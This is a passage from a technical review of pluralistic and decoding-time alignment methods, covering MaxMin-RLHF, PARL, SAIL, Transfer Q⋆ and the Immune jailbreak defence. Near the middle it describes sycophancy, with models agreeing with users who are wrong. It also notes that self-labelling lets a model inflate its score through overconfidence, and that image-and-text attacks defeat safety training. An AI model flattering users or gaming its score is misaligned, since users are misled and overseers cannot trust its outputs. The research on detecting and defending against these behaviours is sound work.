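|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |
| True rewards known | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

Sharing features helps on the reviews task at every minority share, and on the maths task when the minority is 10% or less. With a larger minority, plain MaxMin does better on maths, perhaps because a group with enough data loses something when its preferences have to fit shared features. The advertised gain of "up to 20%" in win rate comes from the maths task with a 5% minority, where SharedRep beat a model trained on the true rewards 25.3% of the time and MaxMin did so 4.9% of the time, a difference of about 20 percentage points. That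 may partly reflect an unlucky MaxMin run, because MaxMin managed 19.9% with a minority of only 1%, and scarcity cannot explain why it would do worse with five times as much data.

In a third test, on dialogue, SharedRep did worse than plain MaxMin by its own standard, the score of the worse-off group. The majority mostly wanted harmless answers and the minority wanted only helpful ones. With a 1% minority, SharedRep raised the minority's score from −0.038 to 0.017 but lowered the majority's from −0.119 to −0.329. The majority was the worse-off group under both methods.

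The accompanying theorem, that sharing features gives provably better results, rests on an assumption that can never hold. The assumption is that every reward function in the permitted class separates responses by some minimum amount on at least one prompt, but the class includes the function that gives every response a reward of zero.

### Whether groups' rewards can be compared

MaxMin's choice depends on the zero point of each group's rewards, which people's choices do not determine. Adding 1 to every minority reward in the three-response example makes A worth 1 to the minority, B worth 2 and C worth 1.6. The minority's predicted choices stay the same, but the majority is now never better off than the minority, so MaxMin picks A. Adding 1 to the majority's rewards instead would make it pick B. Adding only 0.3 to the minority's rewards produces a policy that gives A 30% of the time and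 C 70%.

In the conference version of their paper, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) acknowledge the problem and reply that their linear reward formula restricts the possible rewards enough to make comparisons well defined. The formula gives a reward of zero to a response whose features are all zero, but this zero point is arbitrary. Shifting all the features by a constant would leave every predicted choice unchanged but could change which group is worst off.

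A better reply is to measure each group's gain over a baseline, so that any added constant cancels. In their work on social choice, Wojtowicz and colleagues measure a person's welfare relative to choosing at random between the two options on offer. The result depends heavily on the baseline. If developers measured gains over a model that always gives A, MaxMin would stay with A, because any change would hurt the majority. If they used a model that gives A and B equally often, MaxMin would pick C. A unit of reward must also mean the same for both groups, which it may not if one group chooses more consistently.

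Another option is to minimise the largest regret, where regret is the difference between the best a group could have had and what it gets. With the KL penalty included, this is the alignment gap. In the example, A gives regrets of 0 and 1, B gives 1 and 0, and C gives 0.4 to each group, so the rule picks C, even if constants are added to the groups' rewards. Keertana Chidambaram, Karthik Seetharaman and Vasilis Syrgkanis build this rule into an EM version of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains policies on people's choices without a separate reward model. Their method finds hidden groups of annotators, trains a policy for each, and then combines the policies into one with the smallest possible maximum regret. The drawback is that the rule ignores how well off a group is to begin with, so a group whose best available response is poor has no regret if it gets that response.

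### Personalised models and other social-choice rules

Supporters of personalised models see no reason for everyone to share a policy. Joel Jang and colleagues, whose contrasting instructions Chakraborty's group reused, train models for separate preferences and merge their parameters to suit a particular user. This seems better than a compromise when the output affects only the person who asked for it. Economics students can get the textbook definition, and everyone else can get the groceries example. But the system has to learn what each user wants, and personalisation does not help when one decision affects many people. In the allocation of donated kidneys, which Wojtowicz and colleagues use as one of their test cases, all patients have to share the same rule.

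For shared decisions, Wojtowicz and colleagues propose maximising average welfare subject to a floor that nobody may fall below. The highest possible floor gives a MaxMin policy, with average welfare breaking any ties. Lower floors sacrifice less average welfare. In the three-response example, guaranteeing the minority 0.3 means giving A half the time and C the other half. The average reward is then 0.70, compared with 0.80 for always giving A and 0.60 for always giving C. They prove that a floor works by increasing the weight of those who would otherwise fall below it. Similarly, MaxMin's choice, C, maximises a weighted average in which the minority counts for 40 to 60% instead of 20%.

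They compared these rules using the preferences of 2,387 people who had judged language model responses. Maximising the average and pooled RLHF both left some people worse off than random choice would have. Floors prevented this but reduced average welfare, and higher floors reduced it more. Most of this loss came from a few people whose floors were hard to meet. This is a concern for MaxMin, which always uses the highest possible floor.

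People may also misreport what they want. Suppose the minority in the example behaved as if C were worth 0.45 to it instead of 0.6. MaxMin would then give B about 13% of the time to compensate, and the minority's true reward would rise from 0.60 to 0.65. Random dictatorship, a rule that picks a person at random and does what that person would choose, removes this incentive because lying can only make your own turn worse. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that pooled RLHF is already close to random dictatorship, because its average effect on welfare is the same as letting a randomly chosen annotator answer each query. But random dictatorship ignores how strongly people feel, so in the worst case a weak majority preference can do great harm to a minority that cares intensely.

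Other proposals avoid comparing rewards by relying on majority votes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes a rule by Luise Ge and colleagues that ranks responses by how many others they beat. If everybody prefers one response to another, the rule never ranks the less preferred one higher. Standard Bradley–Terry training can violate even this condition. In Rawat's simulation, with voters split 60 to 40, Bradley–Terry training reversed the order of two responses that all voters ranked the same way, and did so more reliably as the data grew, while Ge's rule never did. But majority voting gives minorities no special protection. In the three-response example, A beats both alternatives by 80% to 20%, so Ge's rule picks A.

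### The case against matching preferences

All these rules take people's preferences as given and differ in how they combine them. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, think preferences are the wrong target, because even coherent and widely shared ones can damage a society. They want developers to train AI systems for competence, within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and respect for the law. People's differing preferences would decide matters such as language and tone, and any trade-off between values within those limits.

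Their main evidence is sycophancy, in which models trained for approval learn to agree with users who are wrong. They also point out that raters judging answers beyond their expertise tend to reward confidence, fluency and length. Collecting more representative preferences would not solve either problem. MaxMin could make sycophancy worse, since a group that wants its misconceptions confirmed may well be the worst-served group, and the algorithm would then train the model to please it.

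Like Kazeev and Phan, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject preference matching, but they propose that the people affected negotiate the standards an AI system must meet. Kazeev and Phan reply that negotiators with harmful values could write those values into the agreement. Kazeev and Phan's own limits raise a similar difficulty, because somebody has to interpret them. For example, they would let a model help write a persuasive sales pitch but not invent a testimonial, and they admit that how strictly developers enforce honesty will depend on what users tolerate.

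Their proposal would limit what MaxMin can be used for but would not replace it. An explanation of inflation that uses groceries and one that uses a textbook definition are both accurate, honest and lawful, so developers would still need a rule for choosing between them.

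## Training reward and policy together, and steering models as they write (2023–2026)

MaxMin-RLHF changes the goal of training, but like standard RLHF it learns rewards from a fixed set of choices. As the policy improves, it starts to produce behaviour that those choices don't cover. Developers can deal with this by working in rounds. In each round, people compare new behaviour from the current policy, the reward model learns from their choices, and the policy trains on the updated reward. In *PARL*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) argue that this procedure uses the wrong objective, because changing the reward also changes the data the reward model learns from next.

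### Two nested problems

PARL, which appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2024, treats the task as bilevel optimisation, in which the objective being optimised depends on the solution of a second, inner optimisation. The reward model has parameters ν, and the policy has parameters θ.

Outer problem: choose ν to maximise G(ν), the average of ln P(recorded choice) over pairs of behaviours produced by the policy θ*(ν)

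Inner problem: θ*(ν) is the policy with the highest expected total reward V(ν, θ)

The probability P comes from the Bradley–Terry model, so the outer problem is ordinary reward training except that its data depend on ν. This gives the gradient two parts. If U(τ) is the log-probability of the recorded choice for a pair of behaviours τ, and p(τ) is the probability that the policy produces that pair, then

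gradient of G = average of ∇U(τ) + average of U(τ) · ∇ln p(τ)

with both gradients taken with respect to ν. The first part improves the reward model's predictions on the data it already has. Standard RLHF stops there. The second part accounts for how the data would change if the reward changed.

Computing the second part requires knowing how the best policy moves when ν changes. At the best policy, the gradient of V with respect to θ is zero. After a small change in ν, θ* has to move just enough to make that gradient zero again, so

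dθ*/dν = −(mixed second derivative of V) × (Hessian of V)⁻¹

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to θ. For example, if V = νθ − 2θ², the best θ is ν/4. The mixed derivative is 1 and the second derivative is −4, so the formula gives 1/4, which matches the derivative of ν/4. With one parameter, the formula requires a division, but with d parameters it requires inverting the d × d Hessian. For a language model with 7 billion parameters, that matrix would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries.

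### The convergence result and the robot tests

PARL's algorithm takes several policy steps, then one reward step that uses the current policy in place of the best one. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that over T reward updates, the average squared length of the outer gradient is at most a constant divided by T. Making 100 times as many updates shrinks the bound on the gradient's length by a factor of about 10. The procedure approaches a point where small changes to the reward no longer help, which may not be the best reward overall. The abstract describes O(1/T) as a sample complexity, but the proof assumes exact gradients and Hessians, so T counts updates and doesn't measure how much behaviour people would have to judge.

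The proof also assumes that the inner problem has a unique solution and that no eigenvalue of its Hessian is close to zero. Softmax policies, which the paper suggests as a case with a unique solution, meet neither assumption. They convert a list of scores into probabilities, and adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. The best parameters are therefore never unique, and the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue and no inverse. The printed formula for the Hessian also leaves out how the distribution of behaviour changes with θ, which is much the same omission that the paper criticises in standard RLHF.

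The experiments used simulated robots that had to walk, open a door or press a button. Simulated teachers compared the robots' behaviour using the true reward, with some randomness, short-sightedness and mistakes added. The algorithm needed up to 63% fewer samples than existing methods and came close to a policy trained on the true reward. After 500,000 steps it could open the door, while PEBBLE, an earlier method for learning from preferences, got stuck. The results are averages over five runs per task. They are good evidence that the method works with simulated robots and teachers, but weaker evidence for the theory, because neural network policies do not satisfy its assumptions.

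### From two levels to one

The Hessian makes PARL impractical for language models, and its approximations have problems too. Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *SAIL*, write that they "can be arbitrarily bad". SAIL avoids them by using the exact solution of the RLHF objective in reverse, to recover the reward from the policy:

r(x, y) = β ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β ln Z(x)

Substituting this into the outer problem removes the inner one. The ln Z terms cancel because both responses answer the same prompt, which leaves a single objective:

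average of ln σ(β ln[π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)] − β ln[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)])

DPO maximises the same expression over a fixed dataset, whereas in SAIL the policy being trained generates at least some of the responses. SAIL's gradient therefore has the usual DPO term plus a term for how the data changes with the policy, and neither needs a Hessian.

The extra term rewards the policy for writing pairs whose winner is easy to predict, which can pull it away from what people want. In the inflation example, with β = 1 and the same reference model, suppose everyone now chooses the groceries explanation (A) with probability 0.9. The true reward difference is 2.2, and the ideal policy gives A 90% of the time. Two independent responses from that policy are identical 82% of the time, and nobody can predict the winner between identical responses. A policy that favors A less strongly writes more pairs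 containing both explanations, so the winners are easier to predict on average. The single-level objective is highest at a reward difference of about 1.1, where the policy gives A only 75% of the time. Alternating between collecting choices and refitting the reward would find the correct 2.2, given enough data. PARL's outer objective has the same bias. The extra term may still help when data are scarce, because it keeps the policy trying different responses.

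### Letting the model label its own responses

SAIL can also train without new human choices. The policy implies a reward, and the reward implies a probability that one response beats another, so the model can label its own pairs. However, these labels contain no new information about people. For a self-labelled pair, the expected score is p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), where p is the model's probability that the first response wins. A 60/40 judgement scores −0.67 and a 99/1 judgement scores −0.06, so the model can raise its score by becoming more certain, whether or not it is right. SAIL limits this by mixing the self-labels with preferences from the original dataset.

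Ding and colleagues tested three versions. On a model with half a billion parameters, the versions beat DPO's win rate by 3.9, 11.6 and 11.4 percentage points, in the order of the table below. The table shows results for two larger models, Phi-3 (3.8 billion parameters) and Llama-3 (8 billion), except for the extra training time, which was measured on the small model. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 favoured the model's response over the dataset's preferred one. MT-Bench is a set of 80 questions that GPT-4 Turbo scores out of 10.

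| Training method | Phi-3 win rate | Phi-3 MT-Bench | Llama-3 win rate | Llama-3 MT-Bench | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 34.2 | 8.44 | 39.1 | 8.05 | – |
| SAIL, dataset responses, own labels | 40.9 | 8.15 | 36.4 | 8.08 | 12% |
| SAIL, own responses, own labels | 46.7 | 8.55 | 50.4 | 8.33 | 86% |
| SAIL, own responses, reward model's labels | 42.3 | 8.37 | 47.2 | 8.61 | 189% |

The versions that write new responses have clearly better win rates than DPO. The version that only relabels old responses is worse than DPO on Llama-3, even though it increases the model's confidence in its preferences the most. This is the expected result if self-labelling mainly makes the model more certain. The MT-Bench differences are small and inconsistent.

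The abstract claims gains over the best iterative methods, but the main comparisons are with DPO on a fixed dataset. Ding and colleagues left out iterative DPO and PPO because they considered them too compute-intensive. The win rates therefore support training on fresh responses, but they don't show how much the extra gradient terms add to the benefit.

The paper also claims convergence to the "ground truth", which the inflation example contradicts. In *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that SAIL had no formal convergence analysis and that its objective may lack the curvature needed for one. They add a reverse KL penalty and prove that, within a bounded range of parameters, the gradient can be zero only at the global maximum. Their version did better than the original on simulated robots and language models. The proof covers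 only the maximum of the modified objective, which may still differ from what people prefer.

### Choosing tokens by where they lead

All these methods change a model's weights, which is expensive and requires access to them. Decoding-time alignment leaves the weights unchanged and instead changes how the model picks each token. This is difficult because a reward model scores complete responses, but the language model has to pick each token while the response is still unfinished.

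Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *Transfer Q⋆*, start from a value function over next tokens. Let s be the prompt and the text so far, and z a possible next token. Then

Q⋆(s, z) = expected reward of the finished response if z comes next and the best possible policy writes the rest

If these values were known, the decoder could choose tokens with probability

π(z|s) ∝ π₀(z|s) · exp(Q⋆(s, z)/α)

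where α sets how closely the decoder stays to the original model. This is the RLHF solution again, applied to one token at a time. But computing Q⋆ requires the best policy, which is what the developer lacks. An earlier method, controlled decoding, lets the reference model write the continuations instead. Its estimates can be misleading, since a promising opening gets a low score if the reference model finishes it badly.

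Transfer Q⋆ uses a model that someone has already aligned, such as a public DPO model. That model proposes the next tokens and writes a continuation for each, and the reward model scores the results. Suppose the prompt is "What is inflation?" and the response so far is "Inflation is". The aligned model gives "the" a probability of 0.6 and "when" a probability of 0.4. After "the" it writes a textbook definition with a reward of 1, and after "when" it writes about groceries, with a reward of 2. With α = 1, the weights are

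"the": 0.6 × e¹ = 1.63

"when": 0.4 × e² = 2.96

so the probability of "when" rises from 40% to 64%. Now suppose that the reference model writes the continuations and tends to ramble after "when", so that the rewards are 0.8 for "the" and 0.5 for "when". The same calculation would lower the probability of "when" to 33%.

When the available model was aligned with a different reward, the method weights each continuation by exp((new reward − old reward)/β), up to a rescaling factor, to imitate a model trained on the new reward. This is sound with many samples, but the published algorithm uses only one continuation per token, which makes the estimate noisy. It also multiplies the reward by the weight, so when the new reward is negative, a larger weight lowers a continuation's score instead of raising it as intended. For example, if two continuations both have a new reward of −1, the one with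 the lower old reward gets the larger weight and therefore the worse score.

### How well Transfer Q⋆ works, and what it costs

The paper's theorem bounds the gap to the highest possible expected reward. The main term in the bound is β times the KL divergence between the reward-maximising policy and the reference model, which is usually too large to be informative for long responses. If the best response has 100 tokens and the reference model gives each a probability of one half, the divergence is 69. With β = 0.1 the term is 6.9, but if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the gap can't exceed 1 anyway. A more useful step in the proof shows that with exact value estimates, decoding never has a lower expected reward than the aligned model it starts from.

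Chakraborty and colleagues tested Transfer Q⋆ on six combinations of models and datasets, mostly with models of about 7 billion parameters. It got the highest average reward in all six, up to 1.45 times that of controlled decoding. Some advantage is expected, because the method searches for responses that score well on the same reward used in the test. GPT-4 also rated responses to 300 prompts from 1 to 10, and Transfer Q⋆ won or tied 70 to 77% of comparisons with DPO and 65 to 67% with controlled decoding.

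Counting ties as successes inflates these figures. If a third of comparisons were ties, two equally good methods would each win or tie 67% of the time. The controlled decoding baseline was an approximation because its code was unavailable, so the evidence for an improvement over DPO is stronger than the evidence for an improvement over controlled decoding. A high reward doesn't guarantee a correct answer. When asked to continue the sequence 2, 6, 14, 30, 62, Transfer Q⋆ generated an explanation that each term is three times the previous one. Each term is actually double the previous one plus 2, so the next is 126.

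The method is slow because it generates a continuation for every candidate token. With ten candidates per step, as in the experiments, a 200-token response requires about 200,000 tokens of continuations, 1,000 times as many as ordinary decoding generates. Running the continuations in parallel reduces the waiting time but not the computation. A small network trained to predict the values would avoid most of this computation, but it would be somewhat less accurate and require a round of training.

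### Adding a safety reward

Steering during decoding is attractive for safety because the system can react to a prompt that its training did not anticipate. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Immune*, apply the idea to models that take both images and text. Carefully designed combinations of the two can get such models to produce harmful content despite their safety training. As *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025) summarises the method, each possible next token gets the score

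ln π(token | prompt and text so far) + λ · safety reward

where λ plays the role of 1/α. Suppose a model is 70% likely to begin complying with a harmful request and 30% likely to begin refusing. If the safety rewards are −2 and 1 and λ = 1, the probability of refusing rises to 90%.

Immune lowered the success rate of text-based attacks on LLaVA-1.6, an open vision-language model, by 57.82% compared with the undefended model and 16.78% compared with the best existing defence. These figures are apparently percentage points. Across several models, the average success rate fell from 52.6% to 11.5%, while the average score on a test of general visual ability fell only from 34.1 to 33.8. AdaShield, a defence that adds a safety instruction to the prompt, left 24.6% of attacks successful and lowered the ability score to 27.3. Immune was 14% slower than the undefended version of one model and 139%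 slower than that of another.

One experiment tested whether the benefit comes from decoding or just from a good reward. Attacks on the vision-language model Qwen-VL succeeded 23.0% of the time without a defence and 18.1% after DPO training. Steering the original model with the reward implied by that DPO model lowered the rate to 15.3% with controlled decoding and 12.1% with Transfer Q⋆'s approach. Immune's own version lowered it to 8.6%. So decoding added protection even when it used the same preferences as training.

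These tests used fixed collections of attacks, whereas a deployed system would face attackers who know about the defence or can adjust their prompts after a failure. The paper's theorem offers little reassurance, because its proof bounds part of the loss in safety by the maximum reward times the total variation distance between ordinary and attacking prompts. If the two kinds of prompt look nothing alike, the distance is close to 1, and the bound allows nearly the largest possible loss.

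Later work has adopted the approach but has not settled how robust it is. *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* reports that Immune greatly reduces attack success with a modest loss of usefulness. Its implementation has GPT-4o judge partial responses during decoding, which makes the defence depend on a second large model. In *ETA*, Ding, Li and Zhang (2025) propose another safety method, which works in two phases while the model is running. They argue that existing defences either need too much data and computation or fail to keep responses both safe and useful.

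Ghosal, Immune's first author, continues this work in *Steering Generative AI on the fly* (2026), which describes SafeThink. SafeThink steers only the first one to three steps of a model's reasoning and lowers attack success by up to 45%. This should take much less compute than scoring every token. Another method, SITAlign, maximises one reward while keeping others above set thresholds, much like the welfare floors that Wojtowicz and colleagues propose for groups of people.

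Altered inputs are a more immediate danger when a model controls a machine. Chakraborty also worked on *Highlighting the Safety Concerns of Deploying LLMs/VLMs in Robotics*, a study of how changes to instructions or camera images affect robots that rely on language and vision-language models.

### The 2026 thesis

Chakraborty's thesis covers both lines of work, with the bilevel work and MaxMin-RLHF in the part on training and Transfer Q⋆ and Immune in the part on decoding. Both parts use the exact solution of the RLHF objective. SAIL uses it to derive a reward from a policy, and Transfer Q⋆ uses it to choose tokens according to a reward. Training is done once and gives every user the same policy, while decoding requires extra computation for each response but can use a different reward each time.

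The thesis extends decoding to several specialised agents, using estimated values to decide which one acts at each point. It also studies test-time scaling, which uses more computation to improve a reasoning model's answers. Ghosal reports that letting a model think for longer helps less and less, and eventually makes results worse, because its outputs become more variable. Dividing the same number of tokens among independent lines of reasoning raised accuracy by up to 22%.
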